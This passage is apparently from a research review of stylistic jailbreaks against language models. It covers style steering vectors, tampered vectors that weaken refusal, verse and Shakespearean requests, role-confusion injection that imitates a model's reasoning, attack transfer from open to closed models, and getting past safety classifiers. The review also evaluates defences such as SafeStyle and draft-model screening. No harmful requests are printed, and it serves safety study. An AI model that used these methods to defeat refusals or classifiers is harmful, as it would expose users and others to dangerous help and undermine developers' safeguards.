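Kim and Jurgens provide the best evidence for the last stage. They wrote prompts that combined up to ten of 1,010 style features, such as using humour or short words. Three open models answered 300,000 real questions in these styles, giving 1.8 million answers, each with a known style prompt. A separate encoder, trained to place texts by the same author close together, turned each answer into a style vector. They then trained a small network to pass this vector to a language model, which wrote out the style prompt.

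Their decoder recovered the original prompts much better than language models that read the text and described its style. But those models also scored worse than a prompt drawn at random from the dataset. A random prompt usually describes the wrong style, so the scores must depend partly on how closely the wording matches the dataset's way of phrasing prompts.

A better test is whether new answers written from the recovered prompt have the original style. Kim and Jurgens report that their method reduced the style distance by 12.9% compared with the baselines when a model wrote the original text, and by 26.1% when a person did. The trend was the same with two other style encoders. This is good evidence that a style vector can be turned into a working instruction, at least for answers to questions in English.

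The vectors come from a separate encoder, so the decoder can't read a steered model's activations. A tester could instead decode the style of answers the steered model writes, but this would miss anything in the activations that affects refusal without showing in the prose.

*Subspace Rerouting*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct link from activations to text. The method uses probes to find the region of activation space that a model uses for harmful requests, then searches for input text that moves a request's activations to another region. The published example concerns harm, but a tester could aim the same kind of search at a point in a style subspace. That goal alone would not ensure that the resulting text is a readable instruction.

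### Style vectors that weaken refusal

One vector can both control style and weaken refusal. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack on people who download steering vectors. Users share these vectors online, sometimes with the pairs of example texts used to compute them, and the attacker tampers with the texts before sharing them. The paper tests four styles (Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text) on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

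The untampered vectors were nearly perpendicular to the direction that suppresses refusal, with cosine similarities between -0.10 and 0.10. Changing 4% to 6% of the tokens in the example texts, mostly to near-synonyms, raised the similarities to between 0.22 and 0.59. Models steered with the tampered vectors gave harmful answers to 20% to 55% of harmful requests. With untampered vectors, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight cases and 25% in the other. The tampered vectors still produced the promised style about as often as the untampered ones, so a user who tried one on harmless questions would notice nothing wrong.

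Subtracting the refusal component from the tampered vectors closed 82% of the gap on average. In the study of personality traits, by contrast, removing the overlap with refusal left most of a trait's effect in place. The results probably differ because the tampering targeted one direction and so works mainly through it, while a trait can affect refusal in several ways.

The results for untampered vectors are more relevant to a style search. In most cases, these vectors were strong enough to control the style but still produced few harmful answers. A search confined to language, case and formatting might therefore find few attacks. Shakespearean English and verse, which the study did not include, are more promising because requests for them have raised attack success rates.

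The exception was lowercase on Gemma, where the untampered vector produced lowercase text in only 14% of answers, yet 25% of harmful requests got harmful answers. A search that scored only behaviour and meaning could count these harmful answers as an effect of lowercase, even though the model rarely wrote in it. The scoring stage should therefore also check that the model writes in the intended style.

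### When no prompt matches the steered state

The search is most likely to fail at the step from steering to a written instruction. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly general assumptions, steering almost surely produces an activation state that no prompt produces. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. If a steering vector shifts one of these points, the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero.

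The proof alone is a weak objection to the search, because the tester only needs an instruction that produces the behaviour, even if the internal state differs. Two paraphrases of a question also produce different activations, but they can get the same answer.

The experiments are a stronger objection. Mishra and colleagues steered three small models with a refusal vector and an "evil" persona vector, then looked for prompts of the same length with matching activations. Every candidate's activations were far from the steered ones. The nearest prompt was usually the original or very close to it, and it produced the model's normal answer.

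Llama 3.2 1B began to comply when the prompt contained enough examples of harmful requests and answers, but its activations moved further from the steered state. Prompting and steering can therefore produce similar behaviour through different activations.

Another test used a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist interference with its activations. Steering still succeeded on 91% of harmful requests, while a simple text-based attack never did. The 91% is probably too high, because the test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and a better prompt might have worked. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that ordinary users can exploit a weakness found by steering.

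None of these vectors represented a writing style. Steering along a style direction derived from prompts that ask for the style may keep the model closer to states that prompts can produce. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt can come to a steered state, which matters more for the search than whether a prompt can match it exactly.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) provides evidence that the gap is partly due to the steering method. It found that popular steering methods do not reproduce what a prompt does inside a model. Varying the steering strength from token to token brought steering closer to prompting and improved the results, much as adjusting the edit word by word helped DRESS. But prompting still worked better for complex instructions, because they did more than a single direction could represent. A steering search could therefore miss instructions that work well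 when a user types them.

A tester could check for this problem before building the whole search. In the gardening example, the tester would take 20 named styles, steer the model towards each, and separately ask for each in words. If the styles that remove the climate note under steering also remove it when requested, the search along style directions is worth running. If the two methods rank the styles differently, the tester should search over written instructions instead.

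### Content in the subspace and styles outside it

A search will exploit any differences in content that the style subspace captures. Suppose the tester derives an "almanac" direction by comparing old almanacs with modern gardening guides. The almanacs were written for one region and rarely mention climate differences, while the guides often do. Steering along this direction may remove a note about climate from the model's answer because the direction partly represents the absence of such notes. The tester would then wrongly attribute the omission to the almanacs' prose style.

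The penalty for lost meaning won't detect this, because it is designed to ignore the missing note. A better safeguard is to build the direction from pairs of texts that either both contain the note or both lack it. For attacks, style directions can likewise be derived from pairs of harmless texts with the same facts, warnings and level of detail. Even then, a model may represent style and caution together, as the earlier work on Shakespearean English and truthfulness suggests.

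A search can also miss styles that its designers did not think of. StyleBreak could not find fast speech because speed was not one of its settings. The image study's pool comes from four ideas about which kinds of style might work, and Kim and Jurgens's decoder learned from a fixed list of features. A search that finds no attack is therefore evidence only about the styles it could reach. Directions found without labels, from the variation among a model's own answers, could add styles to the search, but on a grid with ten settings per direction, each new direction multiplies the number of points by ten.

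## What model internals and training reveal about the cause

A search can find a style that weakens a model's refusals without revealing why. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023, and other researchers have since tested related ideas by examining models' internals and changing their training. Some of these studies only find correlations, while others change one thing and measure the effect on another, which is better evidence of a cause.

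### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues call one explanation mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a wide variety of text, but its safety training covers far fewer kinds of request. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form but not have learned to refuse it, so it answers. Their examples include the instruction to answer in JSON.

The other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The rules on punctuation and word choice do this by making the usual polished refusal hard to write.

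Neither explanation makes exact predictions about style, but each suggests some:

| | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective styles | Those missing from safety training | Those the model follows most readily, or in which refusals are hard to write |
| Harmful request in verse | Should often work | Should add little unless the poem also makes demands on the answer |
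| Adding safety examples in the style | A few should help a lot | Should help less, because the conflict remains |

Both explanations fit many styles. Safety training probably contains few refusals of requests for Shakespearean English, and an instruction to write in it also makes a standard refusal less likely. The 28.7-point rise this instruction caused in Xiao and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

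Wei and colleagues' best evidence for competing objectives comes from changing an attack's instructions. One attack forbade the phrases that usually appear in refusals, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the 32 requests. When they reversed those rules and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0%.

Their evidence for mismatched generalisation is more indirect. They wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of these requests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo to only 3%, mostly because it could not read them. This fits the idea that models gain new abilities that their safety training does not cover, though the two models differ in many other ways. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's training or activations, and they present both explanations as hypotheses.

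### Whether jailbreaks hide the harm

If safety training doesn't cover a style, a model might not register a harmful request in that style as harmful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) looked for this in seven open models from 2024 or earlier. It used 26 kinds of jailbreak, including both stylistic instructions, and took most of the 26 from Wei and colleagues.

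They derived a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless questions, much as Arditi and colleagues derived the refusal direction. They then measured how closely the activations at the end of a prompt matched this direction, with and without a jailbreak.

Successful jailbreaks reduced the match in most of the models, but the size of the reduction did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. The "poems" attack caused one of the largest reductions, yet its ASR was only 30% to 63% on the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. The rules on punctuation and words reached 82% to 85% on the same models. (This attack does not put the harmful request itself in verse.)

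These measurements are correlations, and part of the pattern may arise because Ball and colleagues measured only jailbreaks that had succeeded. At the end of a prompt, the harmfulness direction is also closely tied to refusal, since adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. A weak match with this direction may therefore only show that the model was not going to refuse, regardless of whether it represented the request as harmful. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, they found a similar but weaker pattern.

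For each kind of jailbreak, they also computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activations for a harmful request. They subtracted this vector from the activations while the model answered prompts that had already succeeded, including prompts that used other kinds of jailbreak. Because only successful prompts were used, the ASR without the subtraction is 100%.

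| ASR after subtracting | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Jailbreak vectors | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Jailbreak vectors without their harmfulness component | 48% | 40% | 30% | 7% |

A vector from one kind of jailbreak stopped nearly all the other kinds. Removing the harmfulness component beforehand eliminated most of the advantage over a random vector in the two Vicuna models, about half of it in Qwen, and almost none in MPT. Jailbreaks therefore seem to have something in common, but it is not the same thing in every model.

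The low rates are weaker evidence about how jailbreaks work than they appear. In most of these models, subtracting a jailbreak vector pushes the activations back towards harmfulness, and a strong enough push in that direction makes a model refuse even harmless questions. So the subtraction might also stop a jailbreak that worked in some other way. The reverse test is more convincing, because adding jailbreak vectors to the activations made a model comply with harmful requests much more often than adding random vectors did.

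Even so, these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. As Ball and colleagues point out, a model could detect that a request is harmful and still comply, either because safety training never linked that form of request to refusal or because following instructions took priority.

### Whether different attacks use the same mechanism

Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks probably share a mechanism. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether the attack would succeed.

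When the training data included every method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five open models, and over 80% on three. When the researchers left a method out of training and tested the probes on it, accuracy often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on the left-out methods was no more than 64% on four of the models, whichever type of probe the researchers used. On the fifth, Ministral 8B, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, the averages were between 74% and 79%.

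This is a correlational test with at least two possible weaknesses. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well on familiar methods just by identifying which method a prompt uses. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if every attack worked the same way. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold for predicting success. If a new method shifts all its prompts in one direction, a probe may rank them correctly but still mislabel many.

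Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models as they answered 100 plainly worded harmful requests. Without steering, the average rate of harmful answers was 21%. Steering with a small neural network as the probe raised the rate to 41% in one direction and cut it to 5% in the other. With linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, the rates were 28% and 15%. The probes had evidently found features that affect compliance, some of them too complex for a linear probe to capture. But the experiment doesn't test whether each attack relies on its own features. That claim still rests on the failed predictions, and the researchers accept that their probes may have missed shared features.

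The two studies are compatible if jailbreak methods shift activations in a similar way overall but differ in what makes an individual prompt succeed. Ball and colleagues measured the average shift for each method, while Kirch and colleagues tried to predict whether each prompt would succeed.

### What verse changes inside a model

Sorokoletova and colleagues examined one model, Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode turned off. The model gave harmful answers to 10% of about 1,200 prose requests and to 47% of the same requests in verse. They studied its attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier word gets when a model produces the next one.

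They reduced the attention for each request to 72 numbers. Each number is the average attention to one of six kinds of words or marks, such as figurative language or punctuation, in one of four groups of layers and at one of three stages of the answer. A linear probe using these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Other probes predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with about 67% accuracy within prose and 66% within verse. Labeling every answer to a poem safe would have been right 53% of the time. More complex probes did no better.

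The model therefore processes the poems differently from prose. That isn't very surprising, because the poems were 3.3 times as long on average, and attention to punctuation was among the best predictors of the format. The weak prediction of unsafe answers doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the harm in the poems. Information about harm could be in other parts of the model, as Sorokoletova and colleagues note, and their method averages away much of the detail in the attention patterns.

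To test whether individual poetic devices cause the model to comply, researchers edited 30 pairs of prose and verse requests. They removed one device at a time from poems that the model had complied with, and added it to prose that the model had refused. On average, each edit changed whether the model complied about 16% of the time.

Removing rhyme stopped only 5 of 30 poems from working, so rhyme isn't necessary. Adding rhyme to refused prose requests made 7 of 30 succeed, but in all seven, adding the rhyme had also replaced an explicit harmful word with a synonym. Changing the explicit words directly had a more consistent effect. The other devices followed the same pattern, and none was necessary or sufficient alone.

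Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse works because its irregularities accumulate and because it avoids words the model has learned to refuse. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, since both the form and the vocabulary differ from those in safety training. The evidence for accumulated irregularities is weaker than the evidence for vocabulary, because it comes from only 30 pairs from one model and any rewording might change some outcomes.

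### A familiar style that weakens refusals

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes an attack in which the user's message contains text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Hidden markers in a conversation record whether each part comes from the user, the model's reasoning or another source. The imitated style is very familiar to the model, whereas mismatched generalisation implies that unfamiliar styles are the dangerous ones.

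The researchers had another language model rephrase the imitation to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument. Across six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Keeping the style but making the argument absurd barely changed the success rate, which was 60% for absurd arguments and 63% for plausible ones. The experiment separates style from content better than the poetry experiments do, because the harmful request stayed the same. However, it relies on a language model to preserve the argument while rephrasing it.

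They also measured how a model represents the source of a text. They put identical web passages inside each kind of marker and trained probes to identify the marker from the model's activations. On average, the probes gave the imitation a 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the actual reasoning. The figure for the imitation fell to 29% after rephrasing.

Attacks with the lowest probabilities succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. This is a correlation across a mix of original and rephrased imitations. Style affects both the probability and the success rate, so the two would correlate to some extent even if the model's representation of the source had no effect of its own.

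Role confusion probably doesn't explain the effect of verse or Shakespearean English, because the trusted parts of a conversation aren't normally written in those styles. But role confusion is evidence that a style can weaken refusals by misleading the model about the text, in this case about its source. A frightened or curious tone could work similarly by suggesting something about the user.

### Personas and the refusal direction

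Role-play attacks give the model a character as well as a style. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether strengthening refusal is enough to stop these attacks. Most of the experiments used Falcon-Mamba 7B, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The paper also tested Mistral 7B, which uses attention.

They derived a persona direction from how a role-play prompt changes the activations for a harmful request. They then strengthened the refusal direction, suppressed the persona direction, or did both. The Mistral test used a different, stronger persona attack.

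| ASR | Role-play on Falcon-Mamba | Persona attack on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 97% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38% | 77% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% | 96% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5% |

Suppressing the persona did almost nothing alone, but it made strengthening refusal much more effective. A related test, which strengthened refusal at several layers of Falcon-Mamba, suggests why. The intervention raised the number of answers that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200. In 28 answers, the model clearly began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful help anyway. This resembles competing objectives within a single answer, with the refusal at the start and the persona affecting what comes later.

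These are interventions, so they are good evidence that in these two cases the persona has an effect separate from refusal. The effect doesn't carry over reliably. Against the ordinary role-play attack, the combined intervention cut the ASR on Mistral only from 86% to 51%, and it failed on two models with other designs, RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

The relationship between the persona and refusal directions also depends on where the researchers measured it. In Falcon-Mamba, the cosine similarity between them was −0.30. In Mistral, it was 0.74 in the activations that accumulate from layer to layer, but −0.11 in the output of an attention layer before that output is added to those activations. A study of the overlap between a writing style and refusal could also get different results in these two places, so it should measure both.

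These experiments studied persona directions, not style directions, and did not test styles such as verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest a similar test for poetry, in which researchers would look for a direction that represents poetic text and check whether weakening it makes harmful poems less effective.

### Attention to style phrases and training data

Xiao and colleagues looked for causes of ASR inflation, the rise in attack success rate (ASR) when a harmful request includes a style phrase. For each request, they subtracted the average attention to the words of the harmful intent from the average attention to the words of the style phrase. For example, if the words "create a list of" in the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks" receive an average of 0.03 and the words "healthy snacks" an average of 0.05, the difference is −0.02.

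Models with larger differences tended to have more ASR inflation. The rank correlation across 35 models was 0.456 (*p* = 0.006), where 1 would mean identical rankings. Mistral's models were generally high on both measures, and Gemma's were generally low. Models from one family share much of their design and training, so these 35 models are much weaker evidence than 35 independent cases would be.

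The correlation also disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks. Style phrases often come at the start of a request, and many models attend heavily to the first words of any text, which could also affect the measure. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention changes ASR, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain what a model does.

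They also examined the public instruction-tuning data for the OLMo models, which are the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. Pairs of adjacent words from a style phrase appeared more often in these data when the phrase had raised ASR than when the jailbreak had failed. This is another correlation, and it suggests that familiar phrases are more dangerous, contrary to what mismatched generalisation seems to predict.

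But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Requests for lists must be far more common in instruction-tuning data than requests for Shakespearean English, yet in the same researchers' test with 50 harmful intents, asking for a list added only 1.5 points to the ASR. The balance of training examples may matter more. A model may be most vulnerable in styles where its training data contains many helpful answers but few refusals. Lists could be fairly safe if safety training also contains many harmful requests for lists.

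### Fine-tuning on one style

A training experiment can test this more directly because the researchers choose the style. Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless instructions and made several versions of each, including one that asked for a list, one that asked for a poem and one with no style phrase. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that mentioned safety. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each version and tested every copy on the harmful requests from their main study, in every style.

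Fine-tuning raised the ASR in every case, even though the examples were harmless. The ASR rose most when the harmful requests used the style from training. Mixing in examples without a style phrase made the increase smaller, and whether the phrase came at the start or end of the instruction made little difference. Training on lists raised the ASR most overall, including for other styles, while training on varied styles raised it least. Training on news stories or legal documents, like training on lists or poems, raised the ASR most for requests in the matching style.

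The researchers also checked whether the model had learned to respond only to a particular phrase. A copy trained on one way of asking for a list became more vulnerable to harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. Vulnerability rose much less when the training and test requests shared an opening word but not a style. The weakness was therefore tied mainly to the idea of a list, unlike a backdoor that depends on an exact trigger phrase.

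The underlying instructions were the same in every copy, so this is strong evidence that learning to follow a style can weaken refusals in that style. It fits both of Wei and colleagues' explanations. The training strengthens the model's tendency to follow the style instruction, as the competing objectives explanation would require. It also extends the model's helpful behaviour to that style without extending its refusals, which is the mismatch the other explanation describes.

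### SafeStyle

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few refusals to the fine-tuning data, in the same style as that data. For example, a developer who trains a model on 10,000 harmless requests for poems would add 50 harmful requests for poems, each answered with a refusal. The researchers tested SafeStyle with six styles and three models, and compared it with five other defences. The table shows the change in ASR against Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning, in percentage points, for harmful requests in the training style.

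| | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Freezing safety-related layers | +15.5 | +25.3 | +26.2 | +31.8 | −13.6 | +24.9 |
| Safety prompt added after training | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 | −26.8 | −4.0 |
| Safety examples in their original styles | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
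| Safety examples paraphrased to resemble the training data | −2.2 | +22.4 | +7.3 | +8.6 | −4.9 | −2.4 |
| Limiting changes to the first words of answers | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 |

SafeStyle gave the best result in every column. Across all three models and six styles, another defence beat it only once, when a safety prompt did slightly better on Gemma 3 12B with code. The models' ability to write in the new style improved about as much with SafeStyle as with the other defences.

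Comparing SafeStyle with safety examples in their original styles reveals the most about the cause. Both defences start from the same refusals and differ mainly in the style of the requests. After training on poems, the ASR ended 16.6 points above its starting level with the original examples, but 1.5 points below it with SafeStyle. The other two models showed the same pattern. Refusals learned in one style evidently don't transfer fully to another, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Competing objectives might still play a part, because refusing requests in a particular style also teaches the model which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

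Shakespearean English is a special case because Llama and Qwen were already very vulnerable to it, so SafeStyle repaired an existing weakness as well as preventing a new one. This makes it plausible that the original weakness came from a lack of refusals in that style, but the repair doesn't prove this, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

Matching the style of the safety examples matters less when the training data are varied. Xiao and colleagues also tested the defences on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Fine-tuning Llama on Dolly without a defence raised the ASR by 41.6 points. Safety examples in their original styles brought it to 3.7 points below the starting level, and SafeStyle brought it to 4.5 points below. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, SafeStyle's lead over the best alternative was 1.2 points or less.

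The researchers also report that SafeStyle reduces ASR in styles not used in training, but the evidence for this is weak. They fine-tuned Llama on news stories or legal documents and averaged the change in ASR over all six styles. With SafeStyle, the average fell by 1.6 points after training on news and 1.5 after legal documents, compared with 1.0 and 1.3 for the best alternatives.

These averages include the style used in training. In the main results, the ASR for that style fell by 8.2 points for news and 8.6 for legal documents, which would lower an average of six styles by about 1.4 points. If the two sets of results are comparable, the ASR for the other five styles fell by about 0.3 points or less.

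These results may not be comparable. Without a defence, training on news raised the ASR for news by 34.2 points in the main results, but the average over six styles rose by only 1.6. For both figures to hold, the ASR for the other styles must have fallen on average, but the earlier experiment found that fine-tuning raised it in every style. Until someone resolves this, a developer should assume that SafeStyle protects mainly the styles in its safety examples.

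## Transfer to other models and to safety classifiers

Models from different companies learn from similar text, so a style that weakens one model's refusals may weaken another's. An attacker could then find such a style on an open model and use it on a closed one. A developer who fixes this weakness fixes it only in their own model. In a product, the attack would also have to get past any safety classifiers.

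### Two meanings of transfer

People use "transfer" for two claims. One is that a single set of styled requests works on many models, which is better called breadth. The other is that a request known to work on model A is more likely to work on model B, which is transfer in the strict sense.

Suppose a researcher sends the same 100 styled requests to both models:

| | Works on B | Fails on B | Total |
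|---|---|---|---|
| Works on A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fails on A | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The overall attack success rate (ASR) on B is 35%, which measures how broadly the attack works on B. Measuring transfer requires comparing B's results for the requests that worked on A with its results for those that failed on A. Half of the 60 requests that worked on A also worked on B, compared with 5 of the 40 (12.5%) that failed on A. An attacker who tests requests on A and sends B only the successful ones therefore raises the ASR on B from 35% to 50%.

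Breadth doesn't imply transfer. If B had given harmful answers to 21 of the 60 and 14 of the 40, its overall ASR would still be 35%, but the rate would be the same in both rows, so the attacker would have learned nothing about B by testing on A.

A gap between the rows also doesn't prove that the style transfers, because some requests are only mildly harmful and both models may answer them however the user words them. If B also answers 10 of the 30 requests behind the shared successes when they are worded plainly, the style can explain at most 20 of those successes.

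The large experiments on genre rewrites measure how widely the same prompts work across models. Bisconti and colleagues sent one set of poems to 25 models, and Galisai and colleagues sent one set of rewrites to 31.

High success rates guarantee some overlap between the rewrites that work on two models. If 81% of the rewrites work on one model and 75% on another, at least 56% must work on both, because the two sets of failures cover at most 19% + 25% = 44% of them. So at least 69% of the rewrites that work on the first model also work on the second. But 69% is below the second model's overall rate of 75%, so even with a large overlap, success on the first model may not predict success on the second. The results for each request would be enough to measure transfer across all 930 ordered pairs of the 31 models without a new experiment.

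### Why attacks carry over

The June 2025 study *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* investigates why attacks transfer between models. The researchers applied 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests, which made over 10,000 prompts. Twenty open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families each answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both 0 and 1, so a single answer could have put the prompt in either row of the table above.

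The researchers hypothesized that an attack transfers when two models represent text similarly. To measure similarity, they gave both models the same harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, at a middle or later layer. For each prompt, they found the other prompts with the closest activations.

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "How do I bake bread?" are questions about pizza, cake and yeast in model A, and about pizza, yeast and beer in model B. Two of the three match, so the similarity for this prompt is 2/3. The similarity of the two models is the average over all the prompts. Because the measure compares only neighbours, it works even if one model computes more numbers per layer than the other.

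The similarity of the models and the strength of the attack on the first model both predicted transfer. In a February talk, Angell (2026), one of the researchers, called the correlation with similarity loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and no very similar pair had low transfer. The 190 pairs are far from independent, because each of the 20 models appears in 19 of them.

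A listener at the talk reasonably objected that a model before refusal training and the same model after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically, yet only one of them would refuse harmful requests. Angell granted that such counterexamples are possible, but replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. That reply is fair for these 20 models, which have all had safety training, but similarity alone can't predict transfer to a model whose safety training is very different.

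To test whether similarity between models causes attacks to transfer, the researchers made some models more alike. In each of three pairs, they fine-tuned a "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers to harmless prompts, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with a Gemma 2 model as teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Prompts that worked on the student then worked on the teacher more often, although the increase was small for the smaller models.

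This result is hard to interpret because the teacher and the 33 attacks stayed the same, so the training changed only which prompts work on the student. In the invented example, suppose training makes A refuse 20 of the 30 requests that had worked on A alone. Then 40 requests still work on A and 30 of those work on B, so the transfer rate rises from 50% to 75% without any change in B.

AIM, the role-play prompt from 2023, scored almost 0.9 on the student Qwen2.5 7B before the training, while the teacher in that pair, Llama 3.1 8B, resisted it. After the training, AIM was much weaker on Qwen too. Part of the rise in transfer may therefore come from the student learning the teacher's refusals, so that attacks that never worked on the teacher stop working on the student.

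An attacker gains in either case, because the student becomes a better stand-in for the teacher. The researchers also optimised new attacks against the students. Attacks on a trained student transferred better than attacks on an untrained one, and the gain was again larger for the bigger models. This is stronger evidence that similarity helps an attacker, because the attacks differ, but it comes from only three pairs and one kind of attack.

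### Styles, personas and ciphers

The study also found that persona attacks transfer far more often than attacks that hide the request in a cipher. In the talk, Angell used "persona" broadly, to include rewrites that appeal to a model's helpfulness by citing an authority or an educational purpose. Such rewrites change the apparent reason for a request more than its style.

The finding is still relevant to style. It likely arises because every model can read ordinary language, but only some can read a given cipher. For example, a model may misread a request with all its vowels removed, one of Angell's examples, and answer a harmless question instead. All but the smallest models can read Shakespearean English or simple verse, so these styles should transfer better than ciphers.

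Readable attacks don't always transfer, however. AIM is written in ordinary English, yet it worked very well on only 3 to 6 of the 20 models. The 33 attacks also include both of the stylistic instructions from *Jailbroken*, so the same data could be used to estimate directly how well those two transfer.

### Attacks on activations

Text attacks are more likely to transfer to other models than attacks that change a model's activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this for a simple case, in which two networks give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently.

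For example, a model might compute only three numbers at some layer, with the first representing style and the third representing topic. Suppose a copy of the model swaps these two numbers at that layer and swaps them back at the next. The copy answers every prompt exactly as the original does, so any attack text that works on one also works on the other. But adding (4, 0, 0) to the activations at that layer makes the original's prose more archaic, while in the copy it changes what the model writes about.

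The paper's experiments agree with the proof. Attacks built in a language model's activations worked on that model but failed to transfer to others. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, concludes that such attacks transfer only when the models' internal geometries correlate. So if a tester finds a dangerous point in one model's style subspace, the steering vector is unlikely to work on another model, though the written instruction might.

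### From large models to tiny ones

Transfer can also help a defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a tiny "draft" model answers each prompt 20 times before the main model receives it. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, checks the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if too many look unsafe.

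The idea depends on attacks transferring from large models to small ones. To test this, the researchers ran three automated attacks against three large models, including Llama 3 70B, using 50 harmful requests. They sent the resulting prompts to six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They report transfer rates for two of the attacks. GCG, which adds optimised gibberish to a request, had rates as high as 0.88. AutoDAN, which evolves more readable prompts, reached at most 0.53, and most of its rates were below 0.2.

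This looks like the opposite of the finding that natural language transfers best, but Cai and colleagues' way of calculating the rate may explain part of it. Their formula divides the number of prompts that work on both models by the number of all prompts, but an appendix describes dividing by the number that worked on the large model. In the invented example with models A and B, the two definitions give 30% and 50%. If AutoDAN often failed on the large models, the formula would give it a low rate even if all its successes transferred.

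The high rates for GCG are also weak evidence of transfer. One of the two small models with the highest rates was OPT-125M, an old model without refusal training, which may answer a harmful request in any wording. Cai and colleagues compared the attack prompts with harmless prompts, which is the right comparison for a defence, but to show that the attack transferred they would have to compare them with the same harmful requests in plain words. Rates also varied by topic, often exceeding 0.6 for hacking and violence but generally staying lower for fraud, so they depend on the request as well as the attack.

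The defence doesn't need perfect transfer, because harmless prompts produced almost no unsafe drafts, so even a few out of 20 are a useful warning. The draft method reduced the failure rate by an average of 57% for GCG and just under 8% for AutoDAN, compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone. Both methods let through 98% of harmless prompts.

None of the three attacks is a styled request, and verse might be difficult for this defence. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that some small models resisted their poems because these models could not interpret the metaphors. A tiny draft model might misinterpret a poem and write 20 harmless drafts, so the system would pass the poem to a large model that can interpret it.

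### Classifiers and style

A classifier that reads only the prompt can miss an attack that is obvious from the answer. Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama 3 70B. In one example from Cai and colleagues, it labelled a prompt safe but flagged the exchange once it could also read the answer. The same may happen when a poem gets an answer in plain prose.

Evidence is mixed on whether style affects how safety classifiers judge answers. The rewrites in *D-Judge* could shift Llama Guard's harm score, but in Xiao and colleagues' study of format phrases, two classifiers largely agreed with GPT-4o. That study covered common formats like lists, articles and tutorials, so the agreement may not extend to archaic English or verse.

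Measuring each part of a product separately isn't enough to predict how often an attack gets through. Suppose that of 100 harmful poems, 60 get past the input classifier. Without any classifiers, the main model gives harmful answers to 50 of the 100, and the output classifier misses 15 of those 50 answers. If the input classifier's errors were independent of the other parts' errors, 60% of the 15, or 9 poems, would get through the whole product. The real number could be anywhere from 0 to 15. It would be low if the input classifier misses mainly the most obscure poems, which the main model also fails to interpret, and high if the poems that look most innocent also draw the most innocent-looking answers. A test of a classifier on styled text should therefore also run the whole product on the same requests.

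### An audit of judges and classifiers

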